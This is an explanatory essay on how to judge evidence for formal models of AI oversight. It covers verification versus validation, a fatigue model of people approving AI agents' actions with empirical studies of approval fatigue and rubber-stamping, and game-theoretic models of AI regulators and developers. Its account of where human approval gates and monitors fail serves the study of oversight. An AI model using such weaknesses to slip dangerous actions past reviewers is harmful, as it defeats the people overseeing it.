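# What counts as evidence for formal models of AI oversight

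## Formal models, simulations, and the difference between verification and validation

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking what an AI system or its developer does, with some power to correct any problems found. People, institutions or other AI systems can do the checking. An engineer who reads AI-written code before it goes live is doing oversight, and so is a government agency that inspects a developer's safety tests.

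Researchers have begun to describe AI oversight mathematically. They write equations for how often a tired reviewer misses an error, treat a regulator and a developer as players in a game, prove theorems about debates between AI systems in front of a judge, and calculate how far a chain of weaker models can supervise a stronger one. The oversight systems are new, and some exist only as proposals, so they have little track record. Trials are hard to run because they take up skilled people's time and sometimes need the cooperation of a whole company. Some failures would also be too harmful to cause deliberately just to test whether the overseers would catch them.

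Engineers have faced this last difficulty before. *Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003), a report for the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, lists cases that nobody can ever test physically, including the catastrophic failure of a full-scale reactor containment building and a nuclear weapon caught in a transport accident. People who must make decisions about such cases in advance have to rely on models, and they need to know how far they can trust a given model.

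### Models, parameters and simulations

The glossary of the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) defines a model as a representation of some portion of the world in a form that is easy to manipulate. A formal model consists of equations, a game or a computer program, from which people derive conclusions. Its target is the real system that the modeller wants to describe, such as the reviewers at a particular company. Its parameters are the numbers that stay fixed during a calculation, such as the share of faults that a reviewer misses. Modellers can estimate a parameter from observations, but the National Research Council notes that they often assume a value instead. Calibration means choosing parameter values so that the model's output fits data. Rider's *A Rogue's Gallery of V&V Practice* (2009) uses the blunter word "tuning".

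In the narrow sense, a simulation is a run of a program that mimics the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* also gives a broader sense, which covers everything from choosing a model to drawing inferences about the target. The narrow sense is safer here because those inferences are what is in dispute. Many simulations of oversight are Monte Carlo simulations, in which the programmer sets the probabilities and the computer draws thousands or millions of random cases from them.

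Verification is checking that a program or derivation correctly works out what the model's assumptions imply. Validation is checking against observation that the model describes its target well enough for its intended use. The most quoted wording of the contrast comes from the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 matched verification to the question "Am I building the product right?" and validation to "Am I building the right product?" Roache (1998), who works on fluid simulation, adapted this for modellers as solving the equations right and solving the right equations.

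Suppose a modeller believes that reviewers miss 10% of faults but types 0.01 into the program instead of 0.1. This is a failure of verification, and a colleague can find it by checking the code against the intended value. Now suppose the modeller types 0.1 correctly, but reviewers at the company being modelled miss 30% of faults. The program then does what the modeller intended, but its answers are wrong. This is a failure of validation, and reading the code would not reveal it, so someone has to measure how many faults the reviewers miss.

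### Three checks on a simulation model

Sargent (2013), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, describes three checks. Conceptual model validation checks that the theories and assumptions behind the model are correct and that its structure is reasonable for its purpose. Computerized model verification checks that the program implements the conceptual model correctly. Operational validation checks that the output is accurate enough for the model's purpose across the full range of conditions it is meant for. All three depend on adequate and correct data, and Sargent notes that data problems are often why attempts at validation fail.

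For conceptual validation, Sargent wants modellers to test their assumptions statistically, using data from the system itself. One example he gives is the assumption that the data are independent.

He describes techniques for operational validation that vary widely in strength. In historical data validation, the modeller builds the model with part of the data and tests it on the rest. This is a held-out test, meaning a comparison with data that was not used to build or calibrate the model. In predictive validation, the modeller forecasts what the system will do, and then somebody observes what it does, perhaps in a field trial. Face validity is much weaker, since it means asking knowledgeable people whether the model and its behaviour look reasonable. The National Research Council advises against relying on it alone.

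Validity in this sense depends on the model's purpose. A model accurate enough to rank two review procedures may be useless for estimating how many faults will get through. Sargent therefore asks modellers to specify the accuracy they need before building the model or very early on. He also distinguishes the model builder's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a valid model, from the model user's risk, which is the chance of accepting an invalid one. He regards the user's risk as the one to keep small. This risk matters in oversight because a company that accepts an overly optimistic model of its reviewers will release systems with fewer checks than it needs.

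When nobody can observe the target, Sargent says, very high confidence in a model is usually out of reach. Modellers can still explore how the model behaves under many conditions and compare it with other valid models. If the target does not yet exist, theories about it remain what he calls proposed theories until it does. Some writers on the earth sciences go further and hold that nobody can ever validate a model of an open system. A good deal of AI oversight cannot be observed or does not exist yet, though this is seldom true of all of it. The AI system that worries people may lie in the future, but reviewers, inspectors and judges already exist, and so do their error rates.

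### Other meanings of the words

Software engineering uses the two words differently. In *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, Collofello (1988) explains that validation means evaluating the finished program to make sure that it is free from failures and complies with its requirements, while verification means checking that each phase of development meets the requirements set by the previous phase. He warns that the terminology is often confusing. A program can pass validation in this sense without anyone comparing it with a real-world system, because it is judged against a document.

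Even people who simulate physical systems disagree about what validation means. Oberkampf and colleagues define it as measuring how closely computed results agree with experimental ones, and they treat whether the agreement is good enough for a given use as a separate question. They contrast this with the US Department of Defense's view, in which validation includes judging adequacy, as it does for Sargent and in the definition above. They also complain that researchers in structural dynamics, the study of how structures vibrate and deform, have long used "model validation" to mean calibration, which is adjusting unknown parameters until the model reproduces the measurements. Calibration is useful, but fitting a model to a set of measurements does not test it against them.

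Operations research models such things as industrial planning and military conflict. Oberkampf and colleagues observe that accuracy in this field proved so hard to assess that verification and validation came to be more about credibility, or the power to elicit belief. Models of AI oversight are far more like these models of human organisations than like models of airflow. So when a paper reports that simulations "validated" a model of oversight, the reader has to find out what the simulations were compared with. If they were compared with the model's own equations, the paper is describing verification.

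### Why a simulation cannot confirm its own assumptions

A researcher might write down a model of an oversight arrangement, program the same assumptions into a simulation, and find that the output matches the equations. This is an assumption-sharing simulation, meaning one that builds in the assumptions of the model it is supposed to test. How much does the match support the model?

Statisticians measure the support that an observation gives to a hypothesis with a likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Let A be the claim that the model's assumptions hold in the target, and let E be the output of the simulation. Bayes's theorem then gives

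odds on A after seeing E = odds on A before × P(E | A) / P(E | not A).

A likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies the odds by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The output of a simulation depends on the program and its random numbers, not on the target system. The program therefore returns E with the same probability whether or not its assumptions are true of the world. This makes the likelihood ratio 1, so the result cannot support the model. Running more cases does not help, because each one also has a ratio of 1 and so does their product.

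Competent modellers choose their assumptions with some knowledge of the target, so the presence of an assumption in the program may be a reason to believe it. That reason is only as good as what the modeller knew before running the program, and the run does not strengthen it.

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations are Inferences and not Experiments*, reach a closely related conclusion without using probabilities. They argue that a Monte Carlo simulation yields knowledge in the way an argument does, by inference from the assumptions built into it. Random draws can make the simulation look like a series of experiments, and the National Research Council's glossary describes the runs as the outcomes of one, but Beisbart and Norton reply that randomness adds no new source of information about the world.

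Not all philosophers accept that description. Boge's *Why computer simulations are not inferences* grants that simulations respect the logic of deductive arguments but denies that they work like arguments in practice or that people learn from them in the same way. Boge prefers to call them surrogate experiments, which people knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of thing. This may well be a better account of working with simulations, but it does not seem to weaken the likelihood argument, because an experiment on the wrong kind of thing is evidence about the right kind only if there is independent reason to think the two are alike.

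### What a simulation is evidence for

A good reply is that the calculation above treats the researcher as someone who already sees everything the assumptions imply, and nobody does. A researcher can do the sum on paper for two reviewers, but when fifty reviewers consult one another and the queue grows whenever they fall behind, running the program may be the only practical way to find out what follows. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, holds both that simulations are arguments and that scientists learn new things about nature from them. These claims are compatible because a person can accept every premise of an argument and still be surprised by its conclusion.

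So the simulation is evidence that the assumptions imply the result, which is a different claim from the one the word "validated" suggests. If the assumptions imply the result, the result is at least as probable as the assumptions. Someone who is 80% sure that the assumptions are all true, and who had no opinion about the result, should be at least 80% sure of the result after the run, or a little less to allow for bugs. That confidence in the assumptions has to come from observing the target. It can be hard to reach because a model usually has several assumptions. If five independent assumptions are each 80% probable, the probability that all five are true is only about 33%.

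The same inequality can count against a model. If people have good reason to think R is false, then discovering that A implies R gives them reason to doubt A. This is how an absurd output discredits a simulation's assumptions, and it is the sensible part of face validity. But the evidence against the model is still what people already knew about the target, and the simulation only showed them that this knowledge was relevant.

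Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, ask when people who rely on a simulation's output are justified in believing it. No one can survey every step of a large computation, and if justified belief required that, hardly any simulation would justify belief. They answer that researchers may trust a simulation when it is a reliable process, and they name four grounds for judging it reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis (checking whether a conclusion survives when the assumptions change), a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. They say they are looking for procedures external to the simulation. On their account, trust in the assumptions may be necessary but is not sufficient.

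Oberkampf and colleagues treat verification as the first step of validation, because several errors can cancel out and make a faulty program's output match the data by accident.

### Two reviewers

One assumption can greatly change a model's result. Suppose two reviewers check the same AI-written code, and each misses 10% of the faults. What share do both miss?

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, 1% of faults will get past both. A researcher who wants to "test" this can simulate a million faults, with each simulated reviewer independently missing each fault with probability 0.1. About 10,000 faults will get past both, give or take a hundred. The resulting estimate of 1.00%, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points, looks extremely solid.

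But reviewers may have had the same training, and some faults are hard for everybody. Write q for the share that each reviewer misses, and score each reviewer 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has variance q(1−q), and the covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss, minus q². The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the variance, so that

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1−q).

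With q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, which is five and a half times the rate the simulation predicted. Once the first reviewer has missed a fault, the second misses it 55% of the time instead of 10%. If the correlation were perfect, 10% of faults would get past both reviewers, and the second would catch none that the first had missed.

Nobody could learn any of this from the million simulated cases. The programmer set ρ to zero, probably without thinking of it as a choice, and the narrow margin of error reflects only how precisely the computer worked out the consequences. Calibration would not have helped either. The researcher could have carefully measured each reviewer's miss rate and found exactly 10% for both, since that rate is the same whether or not their errors are independent.

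A researcher who did think of ρ could make it a parameter and run the program for many values between 0 and 1. This sensitivity analysis would be worth doing. It would show that the answer ranges from 1% to 10%, but not where real reviewers fall in that range. The size of the range is a good reason to measure ρ, and Sargent advises making sensitive parameters sufficiently accurate before anyone uses the model.

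Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, reports a study that compared several techniques for forecasting software errors with the errors testers found. The forecasts were generally not close, and they varied considerably with details such as when the sampling began. Boehm thought the most likely cause was that the forecasting models assumed independent errors, whereas the real errors depended strongly on the order in which the testers pursued their objectives. Another set of forecasts did much better, using data from settings where errors were closer to independent, such as trouble reports on a computer system in steady use. Simulated errors from the same forecasting models would have been independent by construction, so records of real errors were needed to expose the problem.

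A small set of records can be enough to test whether the two reviewers' errors are independent. Suppose the company plants 200 faults in code that both reviewers then check without conferring. If their errors are independent, both should miss about 2 of the 200; at a correlation of 0.5, both should miss about 11. A count of 11 would favour the correlated model by a likelihood ratio of roughly 21,000 to 1, while a count of 2 would favour the independent model by about 330 to 1. The million simulated faults could not have counted against either model, because their likelihood ratio was exactly 1.

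Planted faults only approximate the faults the company cares about, which are those an AI system introduces by itself. Those may be subtler, or may mislead both reviewers in the same way. For systems that are too large or dangerous to test whole, Oberkampf and colleagues similarly recommend comparing the model with experiments on simpler parts and inferring from those to the complete system. They regard past agreement between model and experiment as a historical record, and think that using it to support a prediction about a new case requires a further inference. That inference is strong when people understand the process well, but otherwise often very weak. They knew of no general method for working out how fast the support weakens as the process becomes more complex.

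## A model of tired human reviewers

The two reviewers in the last example missed the same share of faults at the end of the day as at the start. Real people may get worse as they go, in which case the number of items they receive affects how well they check each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model runs commands, edits files and deploys software. The usual safeguard is an approval gate, where a program called a guard either lets each proposed action run or escalates it, holding it until a person approves or rejects it. Turan concludes that beyond some point, escalating more actions makes the system less safe.

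### The fatigue formula and its results

Turan's guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalates those that reach a threshold, so lowering the threshold sends the reviewer more work. A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalated it, or because the reviewer approved it. Write ℓ for the number of actions the reviewer has handled so far. The probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is then

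r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. In words, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C. After that, the chance of catching one drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%, forty reviews past capacity, and there it stays. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 has a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

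Turan applied the formula to 125 test actions, varied the threshold, and recorded what share of the dangerous actions got through.

| Capacity C | Share of actions escalated at the safest setting | Danger let through at that setting | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, the safest setting escalates only some actions to the reviewer. Turan claims only that safety rises and then falls as escalation increases, and does not claim the percentages themselves.

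### Which parts rest on data

The test actions are real commands of the kind a coding agent might propose, and Turan deliberately chose hard cases. By Turan's own judgment, 42 actions are safe, 52 need approval and 31 should be blocked. The model counts the last two groups as dangerous, which makes two-thirds of the actions dangerous, an unusually high share for a review queue. Because actions that need approval count as dangerous, the model may record a failure when a tired reviewer approves a deployment to a test server, although a rested reviewer might well have approved it too.

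The guard's risk scores are real output from fixed rules, which scored the clear cases, and one of Anthropic's language models, which scored the rest. The guard sorted these actions poorly when measured against Turan's labels. To escalate every dangerous action, it would have had to escalate nearly every safe one too. This is why so much danger gets through in the table.

Turan tested whether "dangerous" has an agreed meaning by having a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Turan reports the personas as a proxy for human annotators, but they are an awkward proxy because they were written to differ in risk tolerance and so will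 disagree about risk.

Turan chose the fatigue curve's capacity, slope of two points per review, floor of 20% and perfect start without using data on people's behaviour. Turan writes that the curve's shape is "assumed, not fit to people" and that the result follows directly from it. *Headroom*, Turan's demonstration page for the software, carries the same warning. Disclosing this is better practice than calling the simulation a validation, since the program would draw the same curve whether or not real reviewers tire in this way.

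Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026), which simulates experts sharing image-classification work with an AI system. Its curve differs in shape from Turan's, with accuracy first rising as the expert warms up, then falling along an S-shaped path to a floor of 50%, 60% or 70% in the paper's three illustrations. These shapes come from the psychological literature on mental fatigue. Both curves look reasonable, but using one rather than the other can lead to different advice.

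### What the result depends on

A smaller example shows which assumptions the result depends on. These calculations are not Turan's, but they use the same formula. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. The guard can escalate all 100 actions or only the 50 it rates riskiest, which include 18 of the dangerous ones.

If the guard escalates 50 actions and the dangerous ones are spread evenly through the queue, the reviewer misses nothing in the first 25 reviews and then misses 2%, 4% and so on up to 50%, which averages 13% over the whole queue. The expected number of dangerous actions that get through is the 2 that the guard never escalated plus 13% of the other 18, or about 4.3 out of 20 (22%). If the guard escalates all 100, the average miss rate rises to 44%. Every dangerous action is now reviewed, so 44% of them get through, double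 the share when the guard escalates 50, as one would expect from Turan's conclusion.

If the reviewer sees the riskiest actions first, the 50 that the guard ranks highest include 18 dangerous ones, and the reviewer misses 13% of these, as before. By the other 50, the reviewer is tired and misses about 76% of the dangerous actions, but there are only 2. In total, about 3.9 dangerous actions get through, or 19%, which is slightly better than escalating only 50.

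| Assumption | Danger let through when 50 are escalated | Danger let through when 100 are escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions evenly spread | 22% | 44% |
| Riskiest actions first | 22% | 19% |
| Evenly spread, but the reviewer never falls below 70% | 20% | 20% |
| Evenly spread, and the guard ranks no better than chance | 57% | 44% |

The result in the second row holds more generally. Reviewing an action never makes that action more dangerous, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% and an unreviewed action is never caught. Reviewing can only do harm by tiring the reviewer for actions later in the queue. When the riskiest actions come first, each additional action joins the back of the queue, so escalating more cannot hurt. This is true however steep the fatigue curve is, provided that fatigue depends only on the number of actions already reviewed.

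The last two rows show that the result also depends on the floor and the guard. With a floor of 70%, the highest in the illustrations by Zhang and colleagues, the two policies perform almost equally well. Holding actions back helps only if the guard is good at choosing which ones, which in this example means putting at least 13 of the 20 dangerous actions in the half it escalates.

Turan does not state the order of the queue. The paper says only that the reviewer misses a dangerous action with a probability set by its "load position". If the dangerous actions had been evenly spread among the 125, escalating everything would have let through about 61%, 52% and 36% of them for the three capacities. Turan reports 69%, 57% and 39%, so the dangerous actions seem to have come somewhat later than an even spread would put them, and the reviewer was evidently not seeing the riskiest first.

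That may still be a fair choice for a live agent, which proposes one action at a time and waits for an answer, so its riskiest actions can't be reviewed first. It is a poor choice for code changes that pile up overnight, because a team can sort those by risk before anyone starts reading.

### Do people get worse at spotting rare dangers?

Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for a decline in detection during a long watch. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to radar operators in the Second World War, who detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. Hundreds of studies followed, nearly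 all in laboratories.

A trial in England's breast screening service tested for the effects of tiredness during ordinary work. Two experts read each woman's X-rays in batches of 30 to 50 women, normally in the same order. The trial protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, predicted that if readers tire, having the second reader go through the batch backwards would find more cancers, because each reader would be fresh for different women. The researchers randomly assigned batches to the usual or reversed order. Among more than a million women, reversing the order made no difference to detection.

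A batch is short, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues later examined the trial's records for longer stretches of work. They followed 360 experts through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more and found no significant fall in the share of cancers detected. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional cases (95% interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounding the lower end of that interval over 200 cases gives a fall in the odds of about a fifth. Turan's curve, even with a capacity of 50, predicts that the readers would miss four-fifths of the cancers from the 90th case onwards.

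The readers' average time per case did fall, from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. The drop in recalls was mostly a drop in false alarms, but a manager who tracked only speed and approvals would have taken these changes for rubber-stamping. A Norwegian study of records covering 148 radiologists was less reassuring. The number of cancers detected fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%. But the study left out cancers that the radiologists had missed, and nobody had checked whether harder cases came at particular points in the batch.

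Mammogram readers can look at an image for as long as they like and choose when to rest, whereas a radar blip vanishes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think this may be why the laboratory finding did not carry over to mammography. They describe an airport study consistent with this explanation. Baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour caught as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes, but performance declined over time when the images came quickly. A person approving an agent's commands also sets the pace, but usually has other work waiting.

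Rarity is a separate problem from tiredness. In an undercover operation at airports, screeners missed over 70% of mock weapons and explosives. According to one theory of visual search, when targets are rare, people stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one, although they can still tell targets from harmless items as well as before. If this also applies to approvals, escalating many routine actions could lead even a fully rested reviewer to miss more dangerous ones, because dangerous actions would make up a smaller share of the queue. Turan's formula cannot represent this effect, because ℓ counts routine and dangerous actions alike. The mammogram study could not have detected it either, since cancer was equally rare throughout.

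### Overridden alerts in clinics

Doctors dismiss between 49% and 96% of the warnings that interrupt them in prescribing software, according to a review that Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) cite in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The usual explanation is "alert fatigue", which can mean either that people receive too many alerts at once or that they grow used to an alert over time. Ancker and colleagues tested both ideas on the records of 112 clinicians in and around New York, who had received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and 330,000 drug warnings.

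Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was about 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. Acceptance was also lower when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. The total number of patients or visits made no detectable difference. Acceptance did not decline in the months after a new reminder appeared, although the researchers could follow only six new reminders and 46 clinicians. An earlier study of alerts about clinical trials found such a decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

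These comparisons are between clinicians, so they do not show how one person changes during a day, and many overrides are correct. Still, they suggest that the total number of requests reviewed so far may be the wrong measure of load. The number of requests that arrive together and the number that repeat one already answered may matter more.

### People approving AI agents' actions

The closest thing to a measured fatigue curve comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more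 prompts.

That is a decline, but it starts below the level at which Turan's exhausted reviewer ends up. Turan acknowledges that assuming a perfect fresh reviewer is optimistic, and says that the true losses would be higher but the curve would keep its shape. Suppose, in the example with 100 actions, that the catch rate falls evenly from 17% to 5% over the first 50 reviews and stays there. If the dangerous actions are evenly spread, escalating 50 lets about 90% of the danger through and escalating 100 lets through 92%. The curve keeps its shape, but the difference is so small that hardly anyone would care which policy to choose.

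There are reasons to be careful with Anthropic's figures. The company was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers were not protecting their own code. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study did not measure whether any individual got worse. If the testers who saw the command late were faster or more careless than the rest, some of the apparent fatigue is a difference between people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random.

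In other studies, reviewers miss a lot even when they have barely started, and how much they miss depends partly on what they see on the screen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% with a full log of what the agent had done, and 24.2% with a display that spelled out the action's combined consequence. The difference between the log and the consequence display was statistically uncertain. The consequence display's improvement over the conventional prompt was much larger, but decisions took longer, with a median of 33 seconds compared with 16.

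Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, varied the number of prompts. Members of the public supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. People who had to decide on all 18 blocked 59.6% of those seven, while people who saw only 10, including the same seven, blocked 53.9%. The study gave no sign that fewer prompts improved scrutiny, but 18 prompts is below two of Turan's three capacities and could not have tested the steep part of the curve. Decisions varied greatly with the kind of action. Of the 34 people who decided on all 18, 30 let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and how well the available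 interventions work as the three factors that determine error detection, all of which Turan's r(ℓ) has to represent with one number.

Over longer periods, people do become more approving. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and they concede that if the agents had improved, the reviewers were right to approve more. That possibility is worth taking seriously because the mammogram readers also raised fewer objections as they went on, with no detectable loss in the share of cancers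 they found. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may simply reflect a need to keep work moving.

Many people stop reviewing before they have time to tire. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent's actions to go through automatically. For these users the catch rate falls to zero at once, and a guard that escalates too much may lead them to switch review off. That would support Turan's conclusion through a mechanism the model leaves out.

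### Measurements that would fix the curve

Turan proposes a study that fits r(ℓ) to real reviewers. Researchers would place known dangerous actions at random positions in reviewers' normal work queues, several per person, and record which ones they catch. Planting test cases is already practical, because airports routinely insert simulated threats among real bags and Anthropic's vendor needed to change only the text of a prompt. The catch rate at the first few positions would give the starting value, which Turan sets at 100%. Catch rates at later positions would show whether there is a capacity at all, how steeply the rate declines and where the decline stops. If the true rates were 17% early and 5% late, about 100 planted actions at each of the two positions would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

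To separate fatigue from rarity, some reviewers should get long queues with many planted actions and others equally long queues with few, because an action's position in the queue is not enough to tell the two apart. Giving some reviewers a break at a random point would measure recovery, which Turan's formula leaves out, since ℓ only goes up. Where actions can wait, half the queues should run with the riskiest first, because under the model, whether to escalate everything depends on the order.

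If one kind of reviewer had a flat catch rate over the first hundred reviews, like the one in breast screening, that would be strong evidence against the model for those reviewers. A catch rate that fell when danger became rarer but not when the queue became longer would also be strong evidence against it.

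## Games of AI regulation and AI racing, replayed by language models and by people

The reviewer in Turan's model may be exhausted, but gains nothing by letting a dangerous action through. Regulators and AI developers can gain from careless work, because enforcing rules and making products safe both cost money. Researchers usually model such conflicts of interest with game theory. A game specifies the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff, a number for how well that player does, under every combination of choices.

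### Users, developers and regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) sets out a game with three players. A user either trusts and adopts an AI system or stays away. A developer either complies with the safety rules or violates them, and a regulator either enforces the rules or is lax. When the user adopts the system, the payoffs are as follows.

| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
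|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Enforces | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R − c_R |
| Complies | Lax | b_U | b_P − c_P | b_R |
| Violates | Enforces | ε·b_U | b_P − u | b_R − c_R − v |
| Violates | Lax | ε·b_U | b_P | b_R |

Here b_U is the user's benefit from a safe product, and ε is the fraction of that benefit an unsafe product provides; ε is negative if the product does harm. The developer earns b_P from a sale, pays c_P extra to make the product safe, and loses u if an enforcing regulator catches a violation. The regulator receives funding b_R when the user adopts, pays c_R to enforce, and pays v to punish a violator. If the user does not adopt, nobody earns anything, but a compliant developer still pays c_P and an enforcing regulator still pays c_R.

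Alalawi and colleagues use evolutionary game theory and do not assume that anyone works out the best choice. They model populations of users, developers and regulators, whose members sometimes compare themselves with a random peer and copy the peer's choice with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much higher the peer's payoff is. The number β sets how much payoffs matter. At β = 0 members copy with probability 1/2, while at high β they almost always copy a peer with a higher payoff and almost never copy one with a lower payoff. A choice tends to spread when it has a higher payoff than the alternative, so one can learn a good deal just by comparing payoffs.

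Let x be the share of users who trust, y the share of developers who comply, and z the share of regulators who enforce. An enforcing regulator always pays c_R more than a lax one. It also pays v whenever a trusting user meets a violating developer, which happens in a share x(1 − y) of encounters. The funding is the same either way, so a regulator's gain from enforcing is

−c_R − x(1 − y)v.

In the model by Alalawi and colleagues, enforcing only lowers a regulator's payoff, whatever users and developers do, so enforcement dies out. They conclude that regulators need an incentive to do their job. That may well be true, but the model could not have produced any other result with these payoffs. Finding out whether real regulators are in this position would require looking at their budgets, legal duties and promotion rules.

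A developer who complies always pays c_P, but avoids the fine u only when the user adopts and the regulator enforces. The gain from complying is therefore u·x·z − c_P. Alalawi and colleagues set u = 1.5 and c_P = 0.5, so complying is worthwhile only if xz is greater than 1/3. If every user adopts, more than a third of regulators must enforce, and if only half of users adopt, more than two-thirds must. Once regulators stop enforcing, developers stop complying. Users then still adopt if unsafe products have some benefit for them (ε above zero), and don't adopt if the products are harmful.

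### Rewards for catching violators

One remedy in the paper is a reward, b_fo, for each violator that a regulator catches. The regulator's gain from enforcing becomes

−c_R + x(1 − y)(b_fo − v).

Regulators earn the reward only when there are violators to catch. Suppose that every user adopts, that c_R = 0.5, and that the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5, as in some of the paper's simulations. A regulator that enforces then gains 1.0 if every developer violates the rules, gains 0.25 if half do, and loses 0.35 if a tenth do. Enforcing no longer yields a net gain once two-thirds of developers comply. The simulations therefore cycle. Violations lead regulators to enforce, enforcement leads developers to comply, widespread compliance removes the gain from enforcing, and violations return.

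The same equations have a less obvious consequence, which Alalawi and colleagues do not discuss. If all users keep adopting, then over a full cycle the average share of regulators who enforce is c_P/u, and the average share of developers who violate is c_R/(b_fo − v). With the numbers above, both are a third. Doubling the fine to 3 would halve average enforcement but leave the average violation rate unchanged, because that rate depends only on the regulators' costs and rewards. This prediction could be checked wherever inspectors earn money from the violations they find. A lasting fall in violations after a rise in fines would count against the model.

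The paper's other remedy is conditional trust, in which users know whether a regulator enforces and adopt only if it does. The regulator's funding then depends on enforcement, which adds b_R·x to its gain from enforcing, where x is the share of users willing to adopt. With b_R = 4 and an enforcement cost c_R of 0.5, the regulator gains by enforcing even when every developer complies, as long as more than an eighth of users are willing to adopt. If c_R is 5 instead, the regulator loses by enforcing once everyone complies. The paper bases its conclusion that discerning users are vital on this analysis, which assumes that users learn the regulator's record accurately and for free.

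Later games by overlapping groups of researchers relax that assumption. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and commentators, who can investigate developers at a cost. When their reports are always accurate, developers build safe products even without enforcement. The payoffs make this almost inevitable, because informed users refuse unsafe products, so a violating developer earns nothing while a compliant one earns 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), users bear a cost each time they check a developer, and trust means checking less often. Safe and widely used systems emerge when the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the extra cost of safety and checks cost little enough for users to keep making them at least occasionally.

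### Two calculations from one table

Alalawi and colleagues analyse their game in two ways. The first treats the populations as infinite, so x, y and z change smoothly according to differential equations. The second uses 100 users, 100 developers and 100 regulators, and calculates how much time the populations spend in each combination of choices when luck plays a part and individuals occasionally switch at random. If the two analyses agree, the result does not depend on population size or luck. But both use the same payoff table, so if the payoffs for regulators are wrong, both analyses will be wrong in the same way.

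Balabanova and colleagues write that their numerical results for infinite populations are "validating the analytical observations". This is verification, since the numerical and analytical results come from the same equations. Bashir and colleagues add a third analysis, in which players learn by their own trial and error instead of copying others. They say that it corroborates their findings. It is a robustness analysis, which is worthwhile because nobody knows how AI companies learn from experience. But it cannot corroborate the payoffs, which they kept the same in all three analyses.

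A second calculation can also expose mistakes in the first, and Alalawi and colleagues seem to have made one. When unsafe products are harmful and regulators can earn rewards, they list as stable a state in which all users trust, all developers comply and no regulator enforces. By their own formula, a developer's gain from complying in that state is −c_P, because z is zero, so a developer who started to violate the rules would earn more and others would copy it. The paper correctly calls the same state unstable in the case where unsafe products are still useful. This apparent mistake does not affect the two results derived above.

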